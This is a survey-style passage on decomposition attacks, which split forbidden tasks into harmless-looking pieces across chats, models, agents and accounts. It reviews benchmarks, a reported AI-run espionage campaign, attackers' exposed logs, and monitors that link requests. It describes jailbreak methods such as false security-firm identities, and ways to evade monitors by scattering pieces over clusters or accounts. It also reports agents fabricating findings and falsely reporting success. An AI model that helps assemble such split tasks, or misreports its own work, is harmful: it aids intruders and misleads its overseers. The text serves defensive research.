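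Averaging the risk over all turns would reduce these errors, but it would also let attackers hide a dangerous request among harmless ones. If nine turns have a risk score of 0.1 and one has a score of 0.9, the average is only 0.18. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises several defences for reducing the whole conversation to a single score. It proposes checking the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation separately before the model answers, then checking the answer.

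Very long histories can also make monitors less reliable. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors of AI agents could rate harmless histories as more suspicious than malicious ones. Extracting the relevant facts first and judging only those largely restored the gap in suspicion between malicious and harmless histories. The study compared average suspicion scores, so its results can't be converted into catch rates or false positive rates for a chatbot's filter.

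Reading the history adds a delay that Shen and colleagues describe as negligible for TurnGate, but TurnGate also needs the complete draft before it can decide. A chatbot that normally shows its answer word by word would have to hold back the text until then. The exchange classifier avoids most of this wait by checking the answer as the model writes it, but the user may see the beginning of an answer that the classifier later stops.

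Even a perfect monitor of single conversations would miss some attacks. *SoK* found that some can be detected only across several sessions, because the attacker spreads out the steps so that no one conversation reveals the goal.

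## A forbidden task split into harmless questions across separate chats

In a decomposition attack, the attacker or a program splits the task into smaller questions, and a capable model answers each one in a separate chat. The attacker or a weaker model then combines the answers. This defeats a monitor that reads the whole conversation, because each conversation contains only one of the questions.

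*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Someone who wants to build a robot asks about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. The questions have few words in common, and none needs to mention a robot. But the answers are related, because the battery's weight affects how much torque the motors need.

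Even if the project were forbidden, a filter that let through a question about motor torque would be working as intended, and the model would make no mistake by answering it. This differs from the look-alike letter attack, which works because the classifier fails to recognize a disguised word. An output classifier can't catch the forbidden result either, because the attacker assembles it outside the chats from the separate answers.

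*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that Isaac Asimov described this trick before chatbots existed, as a loophole in his laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots each do something that seems innocent, and together they poison someone. The paper calls the chatbot version "mosaic prompts" and argues that hardly any filter on answers can rule it out. Even a bookshop chatbot that could say only "yes" or "no" could reveal the name of the murderer in a novel if a customer asked about one letter at a time. The bookshop could block such questions, but a filter that checked only the answers would let each "yes" or "no" through.

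### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can also split a task between models. Strong models usually refuse harmful requests, while weak open models often comply but do the work badly. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult, harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy, harmful part to a weak one.

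The goal in the main test was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The test used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, never succeeded alone because it refused. The table shows the weak models' results alone, using the better of two methods, and their results when combined with Claude 3 Opus.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
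|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

One of the two methods split the task but gave both parts to the same weak model. This hardly helped Llama 2 70B and made the two Mistral models do worse, so the gains came from the strong model's work and not from the splitting. When the attacker used both a weak and a strong model, the gain ranged from 4 percentage points with Llama 2 13B to about 40 with Llama 2 70B.

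A person had worked out how to divide that task. For a set of 130 hacking tasks, Jones and colleagues had the weak model do this instead. It wrote three related but harmless tasks for the strong model to solve, then used the solutions as examples when attempting the original task. Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for Mixtral and 2% for Claude 3 Opus alone. GPT-4 judged the programs in both tests, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large differences between them.

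Jones and colleagues do not consider this jailbreaking, because the strong model does what its developer wants. They conclude that a developer who tests a model only in isolation can underestimate the harm it makes possible. A new weak model from another company can also increase that harm, even if the strong one stays the same.

### Measuring what permitted answers give away

If every answer is permitted, counting forbidden answers does not measure the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the attacker learns. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer of a forbidden question beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is then:

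p′ × log(p′/p)

Suppose the butler is the murderer, and a bookshop customer's confidence in this rises from 10% to 90% after several permitted questions. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 2. If the customer's confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, that is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The formula multiplies by the final confidence, p′, because the correct answer is of little use to a customer who still thinks it is almost certainly wrong.

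The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. They kept only questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged, and used the same classifier to guard the model under attack. A small attacker model, Mistral 7B, tried either decomposition or PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a refused prompt.

In biology, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. It also triggered fewer classifier flags per attack, 0.34 instead of 1.15, although a typical attack took six exchanges. In chemistry, decomposition again leaked more and drew fewer flags, but the difference in leakage could be due to chance. With Llama 8B as the attacker model instead, decomposition clearly leaked more in both subjects.

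### The price of limiting leakage

Glukhov, Han and their co-authors also worked out what a guaranteed limit on leakage would cost. In the simplest defence they analyse, the service gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. To keep the expected leakage per question below a limit ε, it sets:

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak on average)

If that fraction exceeds 1, the service can always answer. Otherwise an honest user who asks the same questions gets only the fraction t of the model's usual value.

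The limit has to be lower if an attacker can ask many questions. Suppose one answer could leak at most 0.5, and the company wants to keep the total over ten questions below 0.5. If the leaks add up, each answer may leak only 0.05, so t is 0.05/0.5, or 10%, and the user gets no answer nine times out of ten.

No company would sell such a service, and a cleverer defence could do better than answering at random. But the researchers also prove that under any defence that guarantees low leakage, an honest user who wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker can learn little from an answer. Users with unrelated questions need not lose as much. Such defences therefore mainly hurt people such as chemists and security professionals, whom ordinary classifiers already wrongly flag more often.

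The proofs assume the worst case, in which the attacker picks the most revealing questions. A defence that only has to stop most real attackers could burden honest users less, but would come without a guarantee. Privacy researchers have faced the same choice. They used to remove names from datasets before publishing them, until others showed that combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. Differential privacy, a later method, gives a guarantee, but it adds random noise that makes the data less accurate for everyone.

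### Eight models and 600 harmful goals

Liao and colleagues tested whether a better model gives an attacker better answers to combine. They used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from cybersecurity and bioterrorism to exam cheating. An open model with 14 billion parameters, altered so that it no longer refuses, split each goal into five questions and reworded them to sound neutral. One of eight other models answered each question separately, in one to three sentences. The 14-billion-parameter model then combined the answers, with instructions to add nothing of its own.

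Only the answering model changed, so differences in the final result should mostly reflect the quality of its answers. For each pair of final texts, four AI judges chose the one that gave more practical help with the goal. A model won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its text. Larger models often beat smaller ones within both the Qwen and Gemma families.

An AI judge separately checked all 24,000 answers for refusals. About 90% contained none, 7% were partial refusals that still gave some useful information, and 3% were full refusals. The table also includes a score from 0 to 1, based on StrongREJECT, for how specific and convincing the combined text was.

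| Answering model | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Score of combined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.960 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

The largest model in each family refused more often than the smallest but still produced more useful material. GPT-5.2 had the most partial refusals and the highest score. In one example, it declined to help with a deception about public safety, then listed what makes genuine public warnings credible. Both an emergency planner and the combining model could use that list.

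OpenAI's safe-completion training may encourage such answers, though Liao and colleagues do not make this connection. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), that training leads to more partial answers that should not be enough to act on. Five such answers together may be enough. DeepSeek-Chat gave more full refusals, leaving the combining model less material, and did worse than several open models in the paired comparisons. Full refusals seem to protect better against decomposition, but they give honest users no help.

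These results warrant caution for several reasons. One question that Liao and colleagues print still names the deception, so not all the questions were as harmless as the method intends. The four judges also often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3 32B with GPT-5.2, at least three chose the same winner for 485 of the 600 goals, but all four did for only 123. The scores are bunched near the top, and even the tiny Qwen3 0.6B got 0.845. This suggests that the judges scored generously or that the combining model added its own knowledge despite its instructions. No human experts checked whether the combined texts would work.

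### What the risk formula shows

Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why better models could be riskier. A language model learns to imitate its training text. If the pieces of a forbidden answer are scattered through that text, a model that imitates it more closely should supply the pieces more accurately. Their theorem is:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

R is the probability that the combined answer is forbidden when the real model answers the subquestions. R* is the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned the pattern of answers in the training data. The number of subquestions is k. Δ, the excess loss, measures how much worse the real model is than the ideal one at predicting a whole answer to a permitted question.

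For a single answer, the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome differ by at most √(Δ/2) on average, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. With k separate answers, the excess losses add up to kΔ. Combining the answers cannot make the two models easier to tell apart, so the probabilities for the combined answer differ by at most √(kΔ/2) on average.

With five subquestions and an excess loss of 0.01, the limit is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the ideal model's answers led to a forbidden result 50% of the time, the real model's answers would do so between 34% and 66% of the time.

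This does not show that risk grows with a model's size. The limit applies in both directions, so a less accurate model could be safer or riskier than the ideal one. If the training text lacks the necessary pieces, R* is close to zero, and improving the model only brings its risk closer to zero.

The formula also quickly becomes uninformative, because Δ is the excess loss over a whole answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over a 100-token answer. For five such answers, the limit is about 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Liao and colleagues did not measure Δ for the eight models, so the theorem does not predict the results in the table.

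A small experiment with harmless text provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. The researchers broke 100 how-to instructions into separate facts, added only the facts to a collection of web text, and trained small models of five widths on it. The wider models gave a higher probability to the original instructions, which were not in the training text, and their advantage over a matched control grew with width. This supports the idea that larger models are better at using scattered facts, but these models were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot.

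### Searching for questions with the same aim

To detect decomposition, a service first has to find the questions that belong to the same task. An ordinary search by meaning is poorly suited to this. Given the robot builder's question about battery chemistry, it would probably return other questions about batteries and miss the one about motor torque.

Liao and colleagues trained a small retriever, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to search by purpose instead. Like other retrievers, it converts each question into a list of numbers and looks for stored questions with similar numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to questions from the same task and less similar numbers to questions from different tasks. The retriever has only 22 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run. A separate language model then checks whether the new question and the retrieved ones together point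 to a harmful task.

The main test used 334 tasks, half of them harmful, from the data Yueh-Han and colleagues created for their Sequential Monitor. Other people had split these tasks into 2,005 questions, and Liao and colleagues had a model reword them. The retriever's first ten results included, on average, 65% of the other questions from the same task. The best of the larger retrievers, with about 27 times as many parameters, found 59%. With the original wording, the figures were 77% and 72%.

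The next table shows how well four language models judged the reworded questions when they also received the retriever's first five results.

| Judging model | Questions from harmful tasks caught | Questions from harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |

The additional questions clearly helped: Llama caught only 49.5% when it received one retrieved question instead of five. But better retrieval would not raise the catch rate much further. When the researchers gave Llama five questions chosen at random from the same task, it caught 77.5%, hardly more than with the retriever, though it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless questions instead of 9%.

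Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for automatic blocking. In the example of 10 million requests, where one in 10,000 belongs to a harmful task, a system with Llama's results would catch 765 of the 1,000 harmful questions and flag about 900,000 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate on everyday questions could be quite different from the one in this test, but it would have to be more than a thousand times lower before most flags were correct. Liao and colleagues therefore present the system as a way to choose cases for closer review, not as a finished defence.

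The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because all the other questions from a task were already in the store. In real use, an attacker's first question has no earlier ones to match, and by the time the store holds several related questions, the attacker already has the answers to them. Liao and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the system would stop before the attacker had enough answers.

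In another test, the researchers hid the questions among 50,000 real ones from chatbot users. The retriever's first result came from the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added, for each question, the five most similar ones from other tasks. With still more competing tasks in the store, the five retrievers were right 88% to 96% of the time for harmless tasks but only 51% to 62% for harmful ones. The researchers had used IntentAlign-MiniLM to pick the confusing questions, which made the test especially hard for it, but it still did best.

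A company that used such a system would have to keep a searchable store of its users' questions. If one store covered all users, the system could match one person's question with a stranger's and wrongly infer a harmful plan that neither of them had. If each account had a separate store, an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses this problem. Neither design would capture questions the attacker asked another company's model.

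### Does the attacker need the help?

Someone who knows which questions to ask and can tell whether the answers fit together may already know most of what the task requires, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet does not help anyone write a forbidden text, because the user must already know the text to put the letters in order.

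The attacker can have a program split the task. In the hacking test by Jones and colleagues and in the experiment with 600 goals, weak models did the splitting, following the same general instructions for every task. The attacker then needs little knowledge of the subject to get a combined answer, but may need a good deal to notice a mistake in it.

The 600-goal experiment cannot show whether the strong model adds much. The model that split the goals and combined the answers never refuses, so an attacker could have asked it for the whole task. Liao and colleagues did not test how well that would have worked. Jones and colleagues did make this comparison, and the results were mixed. Llama 2 70B could do almost nothing alone and gained a great deal from the strong model, while Mixtral was already fairly capable and gained little.

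In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that on 50 difficult biology questions, attackers got the correct answer from GPT-5 1.3% of the time by asking directly and 45% to 51% of the time by decomposing the question. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing. The researchers chose questions that weak models got wrong, so the contrast would be smaller on a random selection. The questions were also multiple-choice, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure.

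Strong models' harmless answers can help with a harmful task even when no one has planned how to combine them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training weaker open models on such answers improved the models' performance on harmful tasks far more than training on textbooks did.

The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that are easy or that mainly require planning and practical skill. It is weaker when the attacker lacks specialist knowledge or difficult code that a strong model can supply in pieces. It is also weaker when an AI agent carries out the subtasks itself, as in the tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), because the user then needs less practical skill.

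## Split tasks given to AI agents: an espionage campaign and a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Someone who splits a forbidden task across chats still has to act on the answers. When the task is split for an agent, the agent carries out the pieces itself, and any of them can change a real computer system.

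Suppose a bookshop has an agent that manages its files. In one session, an employee asks it to store the advance copy of a novel in a certain folder. In another, someone asks it to make that folder public so that customers can see the book covers. Both requests are routine, but together they let anyone read the novel before its release. The agent never includes the novel's text in an answer, so a classifier that checks only its answers would miss the leak. To catch it, a monitor would have to know what was in the folder when the second request arrived.

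The files also save the attacker from combining the pieces by hand, because an agent that starts a new session with an empty history can continue from whatever the last session left in them. Programmers routinely have a lead agent divide a large task among several others, called sub-agents, so splitting a job is not suspicious in itself.

### The campaign against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

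The operators chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude Code to mostly open-source security tools. Claude divided each attack into technical tasks for sub-agents that also ran on Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents did not receive the wider context. The framework tracked progress and combined the results across sessions.

The operators also lied about who they were, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, so splitting the tasks may have mattered less than it seems. This may be because Claude itself divided up the attacks, so it saw more of the plan than any sub-agent did and needed an acceptable explanation for it.

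According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This is a rough estimate, because the company inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests and does not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It first gave the peak speed in that summary as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

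Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its findings, and Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The individual tasks had passed as legitimate, but the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. That contrast is the argument for stateful monitoring, although the detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations.

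In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum score on the company's risk scale, although it used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how its agents chained the techniques together. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chains.

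### What outside experts doubted

Nearly all the public evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Beaumont's criticism is fair, because without such traces outsiders cannot check the number of intrusions or the AI's share of the work. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, lists the campaign and mentions both the split tasks and the false identities, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and does not independently confirm it.

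Other experts doubted that the technology was good enough. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, they had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. A later attack weakened this objection. In July 2026, agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves over about four days. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight sub-agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique. They cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The evidence came from the attackers' own files, which the security company Dream found, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that Taiwan's Ministry of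 Digital Affairs confirmed the attack.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raises a different objection in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He refuses to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Logs from other attackers suggest that getting models to comply was not very hard.

### Logs from the attackers' own computers

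Programs such as Claude Code keep a record of the user's prompts. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, collected many such records that criminals had accidentally exposed online. The group's *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on these records, so its evidence of how attackers work does not depend on an AI company's account.

Attackers succeeded with several methods, including splitting risky work across sessions and files. One of the most common methods was claiming to own the equipment under attack. Other attackers described the work as a hacking competition or as a search for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report. The analysts saw no sophisticated encoding, so these attackers apparently did not need disguises such as look-alike letters.

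The clearest case of splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran whole operations unattended. Its operators defined more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, each for one stage of the work, and gave no agent the full objective. They compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the analysts found little or no evidence of refusals by the models. The operators had also worded the instructions neutrally, so this case does not isolate the effect of splitting either.

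Some models did object or refuse. One objected repeatedly once it became clear that an inexperienced user was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. Models also frequently asked would-be bug hunters to prove they had permission. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to serve people who look for security flaws for a living.

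The logs cannot be used to estimate success rates, because they come only from attackers careless enough to expose them. They do show that attackers do not need to split a task into small requests. An intrusion into Mexican government systems that began in December 2025 shows this too. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes how a single attacker told Claude to play an elite hacker in a bug bounty program. Claude refused at first, but the attacker kept changing the scenario until Claude cooperated. The attacker eventually took about 150 gigabytes of data.

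Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the 2025 campaign's approach has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. It used a lead agent to divide the work among many sub-agents running in parallel. Anthropic does not say that the group did this to get past safeguards, and the gain in speed could explain it. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards than the older models these attackers used.

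### A benchmark of tasks made to be split

None of these incidents shows what the same agent would have done if given the whole task in one request. *DecompBench*, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first released in June 2026, compares how agents handle the same task whole and split. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the paper that introduces it, requires that each task as a whole be plainly harmful and too hard for a weak model without safeguards. The task must also take several interdependent steps, each of which looks harmless alone.

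The researchers listed 335 neutral actions that an agent could take in a simulated company, such as reading a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 templates for harmful tasks by hand. Each template is a graph whose points are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. A program filled the steps with suitable actions from the list, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, turned the results into written requests. The researchers checked all of them. The final set has 253 tasks in eight categories, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

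GPT-4o also split the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, three to nine per task and six on average. It was instructed to keep anything revealing out of each subtask, so some subtasks are disguised pieces of the harmful task rather than harmless work that is useful for it.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave each one, without its context, to three guard models (safety classifiers built on language models). Meta's Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 96.5% and IBM's Granite Guardian 97.0%. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 95% to 99%. The human check matters because guard models can miss a lot, as an earlier Llama Guard did in the TurnGate test.

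A small share of flagged subtasks can still affect many tasks. If a guard model flags 3% of subtasks and its flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of six is:

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

A service that linked the subtasks could therefore detect something suspicious in about one task in six, even if its classifier judged each subtask separately.

### Results for whole and split tasks

The researchers gave seven agents every task both as a single request and as a series of subtasks. They deleted the conversation history after each subtask, so only the changes in the simulated company's systems carried over. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks, and a task counted as completed only if it passed every check of the final result. Most checks were fixed rules, such as whether a certain database entry existed, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The figures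 for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder are averages of three runs, while the other agents had one run each.

| Agent | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
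| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused split tasks more often than the other agents did, but most of their failures had other causes. Opus 5 completed about 25 percentage points fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and refusals account for only about 8 of those points. After reading the records, the researchers blamed "overthinking" for the larger models' failures. A model less prone to overthinking could complete more of these tasks without being any less cautious.

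Splitting a task also makes it easier. The whole requests described only the desired result, while the subtasks laid out a plan for reaching it. GPT-5-mini accepted about 30 of the whole tasks but completed none of them. Qwen3-Coder, which seldom refused anything, completed about 21% of the whole tasks it accepted and 33% of the split ones. The rise in completed tasks therefore comes from both fewer refusals and simpler work. An attacker benefits from both, but training an agent to refuse more of the subtasks would remove only the first advantage.

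A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, altered so that it no longer refuses, accepted every whole task but completed none. This suggests that an attacker needs a more capable model, at least for whole tasks. The researchers did not give this model the split tasks, so it is unclear how much a strong agent adds once someone has supplied the plan.

The effect was smaller on tasks not designed to be split. The researchers ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks taken from other tests and spread over several turns. Splitting reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 54.5% to 19.5% and raised its completion rate from 31.8% to 44.7%, compared with a rise from 0% to 68% on DecompBench. The DecompBench figures are therefore best read as results for tasks that suit splitting unusually well.

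### How the benchmark compares with the campaign

DecompBench gives a better answer to Tentler's question than Anthropic's report does. An agent can refuse nearly every harmful task and still carry out most of the pieces, so attackers do not need a rare trick. But DecompBench does not fully separate the effect of splitting from the effect of false explanations, because its split tasks also begin with an innocent-sounding reason for the work. The two effects cannot be separated at all in the espionage campaign.

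The completion rates do not predict how often a real attack would succeed. The agents in the benchmark started with access to the simulated company's systems, which nobody was defending. GTG-1002 had to break in first, and did so at only a handful of about 30 organisations. But the agents in the benchmark and the campaign made similar mistakes. In one DecompBench task, an agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value on to every later step and reported success throughout, although it had made none of the required changes.

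A monitor could also observe much more activity in the espionage campaign than in a DecompBench task. The espionage group made thousands of requests at its peak and was active long enough to trigger detection. A DecompBench task takes about six instructions, so the monitoring that caught the campaign might miss someone who falsified a single company's records this way. The benchmark did not test any monitor that connects the subtasks, and it contains no harmless tasks to measure how often such a monitor would interrupt an accountant or a database administrator doing ordinary work.

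## Linking requests across accounts, and a proof of its limits

A service can search one account's history for the pieces of a split task. If the attacker opens a new account for each piece, the service has to compare requests across accounts, which several defences do with some success. But a proof from August 2026 shows that when nothing connects the accounts, a service can stop the attacker only by also turning away ordinary users who ask for the same things.

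### Searching one account's history

Brown and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark showed how much splitting helps with difficult biology questions, also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting helped less with these, partly because the models refused fewer of them. In biology too, splitting had the greatest advantage against the strictest models. The best other jailbreak got 18.7% of the biology answers out of GPT-5, far less than splitting. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 78% of the answers when asked directly, and several ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than splitting.

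The pieces of a split question are hard to recognise one at a time. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 scored jailbreak prompts above harmless ones 71% of the time, but it did so for the pieces only 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Training it on examples of both raised the figures to 89% and 76%.

The defence judges users instead of individual prompts. It keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from each account, and a language model reads them whenever a new prompt arrives. An attacker could easily defeat a system that kept only the latest prompts by sending harmless questions until the older ones dropped out. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, keeping the most suspicious prompts raised the score from 71% to 86%. But mixing in harmless questions still caused many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the flags were correct.

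The defence also assumes an attacker stays with one account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts requires time and payment details, and may itself look unusual, but they did not test this.

### Comparing accounts with each other

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), dropped that assumption. The researchers first built an attack that spreads a task over many accounts. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, splits a task from a hacking competition into pieces, describes them as ordinary engineering work, and gives them to GPT-5.2 agents. The open model solved none of the tasks alone and 37% to 40% of them this way. A monitor that reads one agent's history at a time caught these attacks only a fifth as often as attacks split up within a single conversation.

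The researchers' own monitor works in several steps:

- An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
- A program converts the request and its context into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all users. It compares the request only with the centre of each cluster, which is fast enough for live traffic.
- If a request looks suspicious, or if enough moderately suspicious ones from other accounts have collected in its cluster, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

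Few requests reach the language model, so about 99% of traffic has no noticeable delay. The table compares this monitor with one that checks each conversation separately. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
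| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cluster monitor also stepped in about 30% earlier in an attack. But both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its clusters and scores. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to examine groups of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues say the method does not solve the problem, since an attacker who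 works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still get some of them through.

### Matching requests by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no information about who sent a request. Like the retriever that Liao and colleagues built, TwinGate learns to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together even if they have few words in common. It then blocks a new request that is close enough to any earlier one, without calling a language model. A second component recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier verdict, so a harmless question is not blocked just because many people ask it.

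In tests, TwinGate blocked at least one piece for more than 76% of harmful goals, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first piece normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so an attacker would usually have one or two answers by then.

TwinGate also held up against attackers who adapted. It cut an attack program's success rate from 99% against an undefended model to 9%. Rewording every piece raised the rate to 16%, and knowing the exact weights of TwinGate's model raised it to 18%. Further attempts hardly helped, because failed ones stayed in the store and made later pieces easier to match.

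The store has to be large. One graphics processor can hold about 6 million requests, and it would fill up in an hour at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. Sun and colleagues merged similar entries and cut the number stored to a quarter with little loss of accuracy. They note that keeping everything indefinitely would be impractical and violate privacy principles.

The harmless requests in TwinGate's tests explain why its results seem to conflict with the proof that Sun and others published four months later. Those requests came from general collections of questions and projects, and few of them would have asked for exactly what an attacker wanted. When an ordinary user does ask for the same thing as an attacker, a system that matches requests by their content can't tell the two apart.

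### Two situations with the same log

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* considers tasks that a service refuses as a whole and that the attacker's own model cannot do, but that the attacker can split into requests the service would allow individually. The attacker can word the requests freely, send them from accounts the service cannot connect, and combine the answers on another computer.

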